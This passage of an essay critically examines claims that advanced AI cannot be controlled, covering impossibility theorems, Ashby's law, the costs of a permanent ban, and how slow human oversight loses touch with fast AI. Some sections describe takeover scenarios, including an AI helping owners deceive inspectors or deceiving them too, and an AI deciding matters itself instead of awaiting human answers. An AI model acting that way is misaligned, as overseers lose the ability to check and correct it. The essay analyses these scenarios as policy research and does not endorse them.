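Later papers extend the argument to alignment. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses it to argue that no verifier can certify an AGI's safe behaviour over all possible inputs. The paper notes that the theorem does not apply to structural properties, such as whether a program has at most 100 states, but excludes them because safety concerns what a system does. Engineers, however, often use structure to guarantee behaviour. For example,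 a program without open-ended loops always stops, and a thermostat with no connection to the front door cannot unlock it.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts instead from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. In the paper, an AI is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, so the argument concerns limits on filtering prompts. Such limits matter to anyone who runs a chatbot, but they are very different from limits on keeping the air breathable for centuries.

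### Yampolskiy's survey

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy tries to show that controlling AI is impossible in the mathematical sense, not just that he sees no way to do it. He offers arguments, evidence from many fields and, "where possible", proofs, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He deals only with the case he considers worst, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he argues that whoever solved it could also handle easier cases. That is reasonable for a solution, but showing that the worst case is uncontrollable would not show that easier cases are too. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between to future work.

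His most direct proof about control uses the order "Disobey this order". Obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa, so no AI can follow every possible order literally.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, assess this proof alongside more than forty other results. They mark about thirty as proved, but many of these come from logic, statistics or voting theory and were not originally about AI. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigour and only "under degenerate conditions". The proof covers *explicit control*, in which the agent takes every order literally, and leaves open whether people could control an AI that used common sense or worked out what they meant. Brcic and Yampolskiy also point out that the same proof applies to people, including a person's control over himself. A soldier cannot obey the order "Disobey this order" either,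 but can still obey other orders.

Some other results in the survey come closer to Ellen's argument. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a controller with few possible responses can narrow the range of outcomes. In the simplest version, a controller with 10 responses that faces 1,000 disturbances must allow at least 100 different outcomes. This limit holds however clever the controller is. But the law doesn't determine which outcomes remain, and people might survive all 100 or none of them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm while allowing countless patterns of air movement. The good regulator theorem concerns the best possible controllers, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that a controller can be good enough without being the best possible.

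They conclude that nobody can obtain a 100% guarantee of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and they ask how strong a guarantee would be enough. Over the periods that Ellen has in mind, it would have to be very strong. A constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction adds up to a 63% risk over a thousand years. If the annual risk started at 0.1% but halved every century, the total risk would never exceed about 18%. The theorems do not determine whether the annual risk would stay constant or fall.

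Whether control is impossible depends largely on how strictly an author defines it. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider counts an AI as controlled only if people can fully predict its actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Control in this sense is impossible, as Haider argues from several of the same theorems, but people can't control a dog or a power station in this sense either. Haider recommends managing the risk and keeping people involved in oversight.

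### The hashiness model

Landry and Ellen have tried to produce a theorem of their own with Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who worked for many years at Oxford. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Ellen invited mathematicians to join the project. Landry had already written out his reasoning in a mix of computer programs and what Ellen calls precise analytical language that other researchers could not easily check. Over five conversations with Sandberg, Landry reduced part of this reasoning to a simpler model.

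The name comes from hash functions, which scramble a file into a short string of bits so thoroughly that changing one letter of the file flips about half of the bits. Sandberg's toy model represents the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned as Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. The functions vary in how many logic gates it takes to compute them and how much they mix the information in their input. The mathematical problem is whether a controller can find a test that guarantees the desired output, especially when the controller is simpler than the AI.

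Suppose an output of 1 means a lethal action. If the output simply copies the first bit of the input, a controller can read that bit and block the action. At the other extreme, the output is 1 whenever the input contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit then changes the output, so a controller that sees only 999 of 1,000 random bits can't predict the output better than chance. But a controller that sees all 1,000 bits can compute it with 999 simple gates. Sandberg's model may include both mixing and complexity because thorough mixing defeats a controller that lacks information, while complexity defeats one that lacks computing power.

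*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves the related theorem that any description simpler than the function it describes must get some of the function's outputs wrong. Simple descriptions match a randomly chosen function on only about half of its inputs, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of 10 bits but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ programs of at most 500 bits, so these programs can compute fewer than one in 2⁵²³ of the functions.

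This is a serious obstacle for a controller that has to predict everything a random function does. However, AI systems are not random functions, because developers train them to behave in regular, useful ways. A controller also doesn't always have to predict the thing it controls, any more than a dam's engineers have to track all the water behind it. Ellen therefore needs to show that the lethal effects of a self-sufficient AI have no simple sign that its controls could detect. In a discussion with a critic, he said the problem was how thoroughly lethal and non-lethal outcomes are mixed. The degree of mixing depends on ecosystems and human bodies as well as on the AI, so a theorem about Boolean functions could not settle the question by itself.

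Ellen acknowledged in the November 2024 project description that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" to prove uncontainability from sound premises. He expected to draft at least one paper by April 2025, with a formal version of the model and any proof by contradiction the team had found. He left his stronger claim, that AI would converge on human extinction, for later work, so even complete success would have proved only uncontainability.

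### The 2025 workshop and its missing papers

In June 2025 several of the same people met at the University of Louisville, where Yampolskiy teaches, for the *Limits to Control Workshop*. The announcement described it as a chance to map the limits of AI control and make them a formal subject of research. Landry, Petillo and Yampolskiy were due to attend. Thibaud Veron, one of the organisers, planned to present toy models of control, and Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

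The announcement lists two forthcoming papers, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron, and one on a logical framework for alignment by Richard Everheart. Neither appears to have come out by December 2026, and the results section of the workshop's page was still empty in May 2026. The authors may be revising the papers or may have abandoned them, and the papers' absence does not show that their arguments are wrong. But after two years, the hashiness project still has no public theorem that other mathematicians can check.

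### What counts as a proof

Critics have had no theorem to check, so they have judged the project largely by Landry's earlier writing. In the discussion under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a commenter quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of that writing and thought that the scientific community "would probably consider this writing to be crankery". The commenter complained that Landry's 517-page *An Immanent Metaphysics* uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in non-standard senses. The commenter could make no sense of a shorter version of the book, but found about 50 pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent, if overconfident. The commenter also argued that whoever makes a claim has a duty to communicate it clearly, because anyone can write something inscrutable and then tell every critic that they have misunderstood it.

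Ellen replied that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof, and that he and Landry had switched from "proof" to "formal reasoning" because "proof" misled people. He also argued that an unfamiliar result must take a long time to explain, because otherwise someone in the field would already have found it. Explaining the hashiness model took eight hours of conversation even with Sandberg, whom Ellen describes as unusually quick to grasp new subjects. Ellen thought Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project on that basis.

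Ellen's project description compares the difficulty with that of three famous results. Gödel had to invent a new formal language. Computer scientists argued for years over the CAP theorem, under which a database spread over several machines cannot guarantee that its data are both consistent and available when the connections between the machines fail. Bell's theorem, in quantum physics, took decades of testing. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen adds that when the mathematician David Hilbert declared "We must know. We will know!", Gödel had already found the theorem that doomed his programme.

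These comparisons support Ellen's point that a correct result can meet resistance. They support Landry less, because Gödel published a complete proof that other logicians could check line by line. Bell's derivation is only a few pages long, though testing whether nature violates his inequality took decades. A reader who doubted any of these results could examine a specific piece of mathematics. The hashiness project instead asks newcomers to trust that the model is worth their time and admits that it cannot offer good evidence for this in advance, so a busy researcher can reasonably decline.

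Ellen is right that odd terminology does not make an argument false, and Sandberg's interest is some reason to take the model seriously. The commenter did not expect crankery from the collaboration with Sandberg, but guessed, in a prediction that is still untested, that it would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, with premises too strong to reveal much about real AI.

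### Is there a conservation law for control?

Ellen and Yampolskiy both compare lasting AI safety with perpetual motion. The case against perpetual motion machines is strong because energy can be measured, and no experiment has ever found a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in.

In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen argues that a learning machine gradually loses its potential to run as its designers intended, just as a motion machine loses energy to its surroundings. In this analogy, the counterpart to the law of conservation of energy would be a "control inequality", under which the control available is always less than the control needed. But Ellen says only that if someone derived such an inequality and other researchers verified it, that should be enough to divert resources from control research to stopping AGI. The inequality makes the same claim as step 5, and nobody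 has found a unit that measures both sides of it, let alone shown that one side is always larger.

The closest thing to an established law is a limit that Brcic and Yampolskiy attribute to Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Roughly, a controller that observes a system can reduce uncertainty about its state more than one acting blindly, but the extra reduction, measured in bits, cannot exceed the information it has gathered. If disturbances add 8 bits of uncertainty an hour and observation can remove only 5, control will fail. If observation can remove 10, the law does not rule out success. The law does not determine which case applies to a self-sufficient AI, and it counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it endangers anyone.

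The analogy is also physically weak, because a perpetual motion machine has to work without outside energy, while a self-sufficient AI could draw on sunlight and keep measuring its surroundings. Living cells have used outside energy to keep the core of the ribosome, which builds their proteins, recognisably the same for billions of years. Ellen could answer that selection preserved the ribosome because cells die without it, whereas machines would not die without people. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the selection argument, so the analogy adds no independent support.

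Yampolskiy's version is about software, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it from a podcast interview as a list of premises. Guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done this with any complex program, and an AI that rewrites itself could store parts of its code outside itself, where its makers could not vouch for them. The paper classifies the comparison with perpetual motion as a definitional premise, so Yampolskiy assumes it rather than deriving it from the others. Requiring no bugs at all is also too strict, because people would only need to avoid bugs that kill everyone or lead to others that do.

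*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a better account of the problem. Every complex system has failures, and what matters is whether they grow or die down. Suppose a system picks up one new unit of error at each step. If its controls remove half of the existing error each time, the total never exceeds 2 units, although the system is never free of error. If the existing error instead grows by 10% at each step, the total passes 100,000 units within 100 steps. Proving a conservation law for control would require showing that errors in a self-sufficient AI always end up compounding, whatever its designers do.

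## From "it cannot be controlled" to "it must never be built"

Suppose someone did prove that every self-sufficient AI eventually kills everyone, whatever its designers do. Petillo's introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence* goes from that claim to a ban in a single sentence. Written out in full, the inference is longer:

1. Any self-sufficient AI will eventually kill everyone, whatever its designers do.
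2. The deaths would come soon enough to matter to people deciding now.
3. People can keep a permanent ban well enough to justify its costs.
4. No AI that falls short of self-sufficiency offers the same benefits.
5. Therefore people should permanently stop developing advanced AI.

An impossibility proof would establish only the first premise. The other premises concern time, politics and engineering, and someone could accept the proof while rejecting any of them. For example, few governments would give up much to prevent the deaths if they were a million years away, and campaigners might do better to work on something else if every ban collapsed within a decade.

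The premise about benefits determines how much a ban has to cover. If an AI that cannot sustain itself could cure the same diseases, governments could forbid self-sufficiency, let other work continue and lose little. Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* recommends stopping all progress towards superintelligence if safety is impossible. That much broader policy is harder to justify unless a narrower ban would not be enough.

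### When a pause makes sense

A pause is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and sets a deadline for new AI so that a rival does not overtake. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip is devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17, within the 30 months available.

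Those figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. At half the assumed speed, the work would take 34 months and miss the deadline, and at a tenth it would take 14 years. If research did not reduce the danger at all, no pause would be long enough. If Landry and Ellen are right, the situation is close to this last case, because research might make a self-sufficient AI safer for a while, but never safe enough to leave running.

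In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, given that age and disease kill them while they wait. He finds that the wait should be longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. A short wait is enough if progress is fast, and waiting is hardly worthwhile if progress is very slow. With no progress at all, the choice is between launching immediately and never launching.

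Which of these is better depends on the size of the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. An impossibility result therefore removes the reason to wait, but it supports a ban only if the risk is also high enough. Landry and Ellen do claim that extinction is certain, but uncontainability, their weaker claim, does not settle how high the risk is.

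People who think safety is hard and people who think it is impossible could support the same law for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, so it would be permanent if they never can.

Petillo agrees that the policies largely coincide. *Lenses of Control* recommends that developers build only what they understand and that they have to prove it safe, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous. It also advises anyone who believes they have a solution to check it with others, because they are probably fooling themselves. Petillo calls these recommendations "not that different" from what AI safety advocates usually propose, and thinks the real disagreement is about where time and money should go. Many alignment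 researchers see a slowdown as a way to gain time to build a safe AI, which might then carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one. Petillo would put coordination first, with clear limits on what anyone may build, regulators who enforce them and a public that demands them.

The disagreement would matter in practice if a laboratory announced that it had solved the problem. Under a conditional halt, regulators would examine the evidence and might let the laboratory go ahead. Someone who accepted the impossibility proof would assume the evidence contained a mistake, as a patent examiner does with a perpetual motion machine.

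### How soon is "eventually"?

One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* assumed that any proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible happens, and asked whether the disaster would come before the heat death of the universe. Petillo replied that the arguments "do not posit infinite time passing", or periods too long to matter. Landry is more definite and estimates less than 500 years. But a proof that something must eventually happen does not by itself show when, and small differences in the assumed risk change the date enormously.

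If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% risk. Gan uses a convenient shortcut that also works when the risk changes. Add up the risks for all the years to get a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

At 0.1% a year, *H* is 0.1 after a century and 1 after a millennium, which gives the 63% risk over a thousand years. If the yearly risk instead halves every century, successive centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to *H*. The total never exceeds 0.2, which gives the limit of about 18%.

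| Yearly risk | Chance of failure within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
| 0.1% in the first century, then halving every century | 9.5% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1% in the first century, half that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 9.5% | 25% | Certain |
| 0.0001%, constant | 0.01% | 0.1% | Certain |

Failure is certain whenever *H* grows without limit. This happens if the risk is constant or falls too slowly. If the risk falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original level, *H* keeps growing, but so slowly that the chance of failure reaches 50% only after about 57,000 years. To prove that extinction is certain, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the risk cannot fall fast enough to keep *H* finite. To make the result urgent, they would also have to show that *H* becomes large within centuries.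 Most governments would accept a constant risk of one in a million a year, even though it makes extinction just as certain as a risk of one in a thousand.

The risk may fall over time, since engineers learn from faults and a system that has run for 300 years has survived its early mistakes. Landry and Ellen instead expect it to grow, because selection keeps favouring new variants and the machinery keeps expanding.

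If copying creates the danger, the risk also depends more on the number of rounds of replacement than on the number of years. Gan similarly distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up for as long as a model is in use, from *step hazard*, which builds up with each advance in capability, however long it takes. If designers made parts last ten times longer, the same number of rounds would take ten times as many years, and Landry's 500 years might become 5,000. That would not refute the impossibility claim, but it could change what people should do about it.

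By the same arithmetic, a safety limit for a short transition is useless as a permanent one. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, capping each leading company's existential risk at 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap throughout Gan's 30 months would run a 26% risk. Over a century, the risk would be more than 99.99%.

Whether extinction in 500 years is soon enough to matter depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. Suppose a superintelligence provided its medical benefits immediately, harmed nobody for 500 years and then killed everyone. At the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, people alive at the start would live another 420 years on average, instead of 40. They would be worse off than if nobody had built the superintelligence only if it killed everyone within about 41 years. Someone who counts only people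 alive now could therefore accept that extinction was certain and still want to go ahead.

I doubt many people would find that acceptable. 500 years is much too soon for anyone who cares about people born in the twenty-sixth century. Bostrom does not claim that life expectancy is all that matters ethically. He leaves the interests of future generations to other work and says that existential risk is a central concern once those interests count.

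### A ban has to last as well

If self-sufficient AI can never be safe, a ban on it would have to be permanent. Inspectors would have to keep finding and stopping forbidden projects despite wars, changes of government and unforeseen inventions. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone builds a self-sufficient AI despite the ban, the ban has the same 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. It would delay self-sufficient AI by a thousand years on average, which is worth a great deal, but it would not prevent extinction. For the ban to have an 82% chance of lasting forever, that yearly risk would have to halve every century. Anyone who thinks an AI's error rate cannot keep falling like this should explain how a treaty's failure rate could.

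Selection would also work against the ban. Petillo observes that a useful technology tends to become compulsory, because people who don't use it fall behind those who do. Companies that automated almost everything would outcompete the rest and could then lobby for permission to automate a little more. Inspectors would catch careless cheats more often than skilful ones. According to Bostrom, a pause could also fail if the work goes underground or moves to less cooperative states, if a national security exemption pushes it into the military, or if hardware improves until people can run dangerous models on consumer machines.

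How hard governments would try to cheat depends on what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence, contrary to the common assumption that stopping is a sacrifice. The impossibility claim strengthens this case. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage, but a government that believed a superintelligent machine would soon kill everyone, including its owners, would see no advantage in building one first.

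Leaders are tempted again if the deaths are centuries away, because they could enjoy the wealth and military power during their own careers. A government is also tempted if it thinks the proof is wrong. The same paper mentions that the American Enterprise Institute argues against a moratorium by citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

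Advocates of a ban can reply that stopping people from building a self-sufficient AI is much easier than controlling one. To stay safe, the AI would have to notice and correct countless effects on air, water and living things, whereas inspectors would only have to recognise one kind of object, made enormous by its mines, power stations and chip factories. Inspectors can also be overcautious, since closing a harmless factory costs money but doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

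A breach of the ban need not be fatal, either. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument, Yampolskiy holds that existential risks differ from cybersecurity failures because there is no second chance. That is true of extinction, but inspectors who discover a half-built automated chip factory can still close it. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone started such a project, and inspectors stopped nine in ten in time, the yearly risk of failure would be 0.1%.

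Something like this happened with the ban on chlorofluorocarbons. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen. Petillo counts the ozone hole and nuclear war among the real dangers that global cooperation has averted, but also notes several near misses with nuclear weapons. These examples show that people can restrain a dangerous technology for decades, but no arms or environmental treaty is old enough to show that they can do it for a thousand years.

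Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could police the training of advanced AI because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They also warn that this may not last, since algorithms keep improving and chip production could spread. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, training the same model would take about a thousandth of the computation after ten years. Mines and factories would remain harder to hide than AI training, though smaller and more efficient machinery would make the inspectors' work harder.

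The reply is weaker if a powerful AI comes first and the factories later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses "checkpoints" at which people might still intervene, including an AI's dependence on people for resources and the creation of a fully automated economy. It places both after superintelligence exists. By then the AI might be helping its owners deceive the inspectors, or deceiving the owners as well. A ban that relied only on detecting factories could therefore come too late, and an earlier one would have to cover software, which is much easier to hide.

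Inspectors would also have trouble deciding where self-sufficiency begins. An industry could go from 10,000 workers to ten without looking any different from outside, and the last ten might be there only to satisfy the law. Inspectors would have to judge whether the machinery *could* run without people, which they can't determine by counting workers. It would help if the law left a wide margin, for example by requiring people to carry out several essential stages of production, though industry would then lose some of the savings from automation.

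### Precaution when the argument may be wrong

Nobody has proved the impossibility claim, so governments have to decide what to do while it might be true. Ellen appeals to the precautionary principle. He thinks uncontainability is reason enough never to build such a system, because there are many more ways to damage the society and ecosystems that people depend on than to improve them. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it, but AI safety researchers have assumed without proof that control is possible.

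Precaution does not require much confidence in Landry and Ellen's argument. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI taking over, not about substrate-needs convergence, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, someone who gave the impossibility argument a 10% chance of being right, and expected the harm within a period they cared about, would have good reason to forbid self-sufficient AI.

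However, this reasoning best supports a ban that governments can lift. The strongest reason for caution is that extinction is irreversible and a delay is not. If control turns out to be possible, a permanent ban would make the loss of the benefits irreversible too. A conditional ban gives the same protection as long as regulators apply the condition correctly.

Even if control is impossible, regulators might mistakenly accept a developer's supposed proof of safety. If they had a 5% chance of accepting each one, the chance that they would accept at least one in twenty independent reviews would be 64%. Developers could also learn from each rejection which mistakes the reviewers overlook. This seems to me the best argument for a permanent ban, because it still applies when nobody is sure that control is impossible. But governments could reduce the number of mistakes by holding reviews rarely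 or by raising the standard of evidence after every rejection, and a later government could repeal even a ban described as permanent.

Anyone arguing for a ban as a precaution also has to count the costs of the ban. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths and reduce other threats to civilisation. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, but it may still be the better choice if the surgeon is bad enough. Bostrom also worries that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and make the world more totalitarian, and that a temporary pause could become a "permaban". Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race carries a greater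 risk of it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, strongly objects to Bostrom's case for speed and calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and thinks an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65. He is one of the people whose life expectancy Bostrom wants to increase, which suggests that they disagree at least partly about how large the risk is.

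Banning only self-sufficient AI would sacrifice much less than banning all advanced AI. It would still allow AI to design drugs while people run the laboratories and factories. Bostrom accepts that AI short of AGI, or a specialised use of AGI without full deployment, might produce a breakthrough against ageing. Such a breakthrough would also make waiting less harmful. He estimates that if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would be no worse for them than a delay of less than ten years is today.

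## Could people outside the system keep it in check?

Governments that rejected a ban, or did not expect one to last, could still try to supervise self-sufficient AI. The impossibility argument is mostly about internal control, and inspectors with the power to shut machines down might notice harm that the AI's own control loop had missed. They would need a way to tell when to step in, and enough power over the machines for stepping in to work. Landry thinks people would lose that power once the machines stopped needing them.

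### What people could offer the machines

In the dialogue *No People as Pets*, Landry asks why a population of self-maintaining machines would leave room for people. He starts from the claim that machines and living things need incompatible conditions, so something has to keep the two apart. People could not maintain such a barrier themselves, because the machines would command far more energy and much harder materials. The machines would have to maintain it with their own resources. They would also have to prevent any gap, because a single expanding group of machines that got through could use up the air, water and land that people need. Landry then asks what people could offer the machines in return.

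He divides human trade into three basic markets: physical labour, intelligence (including design and art) and reproduction. He sees every other market as some combination of these. A self-sufficient AI would do its own physical work and thinking, and its factories would produce new machines. People would then have nothing to sell it, so it would have no reason to maintain the barrier.

Landry also describes how an economy could reach this point without anyone intending it. Companies automate customer service early, because it is expensive and few people enjoy dealing with abusive callers. They automate sales and marketing, the engineers automate their own jobs, and investors notice that a company with no other staff does not need executives. Eventually the investors' own AI chooses the business plans. Somebody saves money at each stage, while the part of the economy that serves ordinary people's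 needs shrinks as a share of the whole. Landry's supporters call this the decoupling of the machine economy from the human one.

People's share of the economy could shrink, however, without their losing influence. Suppose that trade among machines begins at 1% of the economy and grows by 20% a year, while everything people buy and sell stays level. The machines' share reaches half in about 25 years and 99% in about 50, yet nobody has become any poorer. If people still performed one essential step that the machines could not, they would have a great deal of bargaining power even with 1% of the economy. Landry's conclusion requires complete self-sufficiency, and an economy that is only highly automated does not meet that condition.

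Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, so people would probably find something to sell, but that doesn't mean they could live on what they earned. Suppose a machine can assemble 100 chips or sort 100 crates of scrap in an hour, and a person can assemble one chip or sort ten crates. In the time it takes to sort ten crates, the machine could assemble ten chips, so it gains by paying the person five chips to do the sorting. The person gains too, but then has to live on five chips an hour, and the land and energy that keep a person alive could run more machines. American farmers kept more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors made most of the animals' work worth less than their feed.

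Another critic pointed out that Landry's argument is only about what people are worth to the machines. An AI designed to care about people would not need anything from them in return, so the argument seems to assume that nobody has managed to design one. A defender of the argument replied that two populations remain aligned only to the extent that they live off the same materials and energy, and that no method of control can make up for differences in what they live off. This reply is about what selection does to values over time, and it depends on step 5 of Petillo's summary, the claim that protecting people takes more control than any system can have. It gives no separate reason to believe that claim.

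Oversight does not normally rely on trade. The operators of a power station can stop a turbine because they control the steam. Landry's decoupling still matters for oversight, because as long as people supply the machines' electricity, spare parts and repairs, they can withhold them to force a stop as well as trade them. Decoupling would take away both options at the same time.

Automation could also weaken the public's control over the overseers, well before any machine is self-sufficient. *The Intelligence Curse* compares a state with advanced AI to one with large oil reserves, whose rulers can neglect citizens because state revenue does not come from taxing citizens' work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome, unlikely but very bad, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Kulveit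 and colleagues, as summarized in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, expect the economy, culture and the state each to drift away from what people want as AI displaces them. A government might therefore keep its power to switch the machines off but have less and less reason to use it on the public's behalf.

### An executive at one-fiftieth speed

Even overseers who controlled every power line would have to keep up with the AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, illustrates the problem in *Control Inversion* (2025). He describes a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. The company gets through a year's work in what feels to the executive like a week. A question that takes the executive ten minutes to answer holds up the staff for more than a working day. If the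 executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten 40-hour work weeks.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, explains how the executive can then lose control without anyone rebelling. The staff mean well, but they cannot stop work every time they need a decision, so they develop procedures that bypass the executive and let the company run at its own speed. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

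Aguirre defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He doubts that they could do these things with a superintelligence, partly because it might resist and would be more capable than they are. The executive's problem would remain even if the AI were perfectly willing to cooperate. Competition makes control harder still by pushing companies to delegate more and supervise less.

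In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), Aguirre describes an AI asked to invent a fusion reactor. It might need to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but if each answer takes hours, it will probably decide for itself. Aguirre also distinguishes a safe AI from a controlled one. Parents try to keep their children safe, but the children do not control them. He thinks people living alongside a superintelligence will probably have to depend on its goodwill in the same way.

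Aguirre's *Control Inversion* and AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argue that control is infeasible on the present course, which is a weaker claim than Landry's. Aguirre allows that people might in theory reach a controllable superintelligence by building formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually, though developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities. The AI Frontiers article allows that people could in principle build AGI and stay in charge through a careful international effort.

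The analogy works best against overseers who try to approve every decision. The slow executive has about 40 working hours in one company year, enough to review 240 decisions for ten minutes each. If the company makes 100,000 decisions a year, more than 99.7% of them go ahead without review. But shareholders already control companies without reviewing every decision, through directors who meet a few times a year and auditors who check a sample of the accounts. Checking 240 decisions at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful decision if one in 50 were harmful, but only about a 2% chance if one in 10,000 were. Slow overseers can therefore catch common faults but would usually miss a rare one, which matters a great deal if a single rare fault could kill everyone.

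Speed is also less of a problem for the danger that Landry describes. A machine that plans fifty times faster than a person still has to wait for concrete to set and for chip factories to finish a batch of wafers, which takes months. Landry expects the drift toward human extinction to take up to 500 years, so inspectors would have time to notice a change such as a century-long fall in the air's oxygen. Their problem would be having no means to act, rather than having too little time, as Aguirre's overseers do.

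### Steering and stopping

Ashby's law of requisite variety lets us calculate how much an overseer with few options must leave uncontrolled. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby derives the law from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

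Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To get the same outcome in several rows, the regulator must therefore use a different column for each. With three columns, the regulator can get the same outcome in at most three rows, so a table with nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes.

Ashby usually measures variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Ten bits of disturbance therefore means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different things that can go wrong, and four bits of response means 2⁴, or 16, different things an overseer can do. At least 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 outcomes remain, which is six bits. In general,

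variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Each extra bit of response can at best halve the number of outcomes, so an overseer would need the full ten bits to reduce them to one. No invention can change this, because it follows from how entries can be arranged in a table, not from what machines are made of.

The limit applies to information as well as to actions. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, each of whom can send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's variety, and the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. However talented the general is, most of the enemy's movements will go unanswered. Ashby similarly argued that Hitler's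 power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, however total it looked. A government agency that tried to steer an automated economy would be in a similar position.

Stopping is different from steering, because it can break Ashby's assumption that no outcome appears twice in a column. Take the household boiler that gives off fumes:

| What is wrong | Clear the air inlet | Lower the gas pressure | Close the gas valve |
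| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked air inlet | Fumes stop | Fumes continue | Fumes stop |
| Gas pressure too high | Fumes continue | Fumes stop | Fumes stop |
| A cause nobody has identified | Unknown | Unknown | Fumes stop |

To get heat without fumes, a resident has to find out what is wrong and choose the right repair. But if they only want the fumes to stop, they can close the valve without knowing anything about boilers. The last column has the same entry in every row, so closing the valve would still work if there were 1,024 possible faults.

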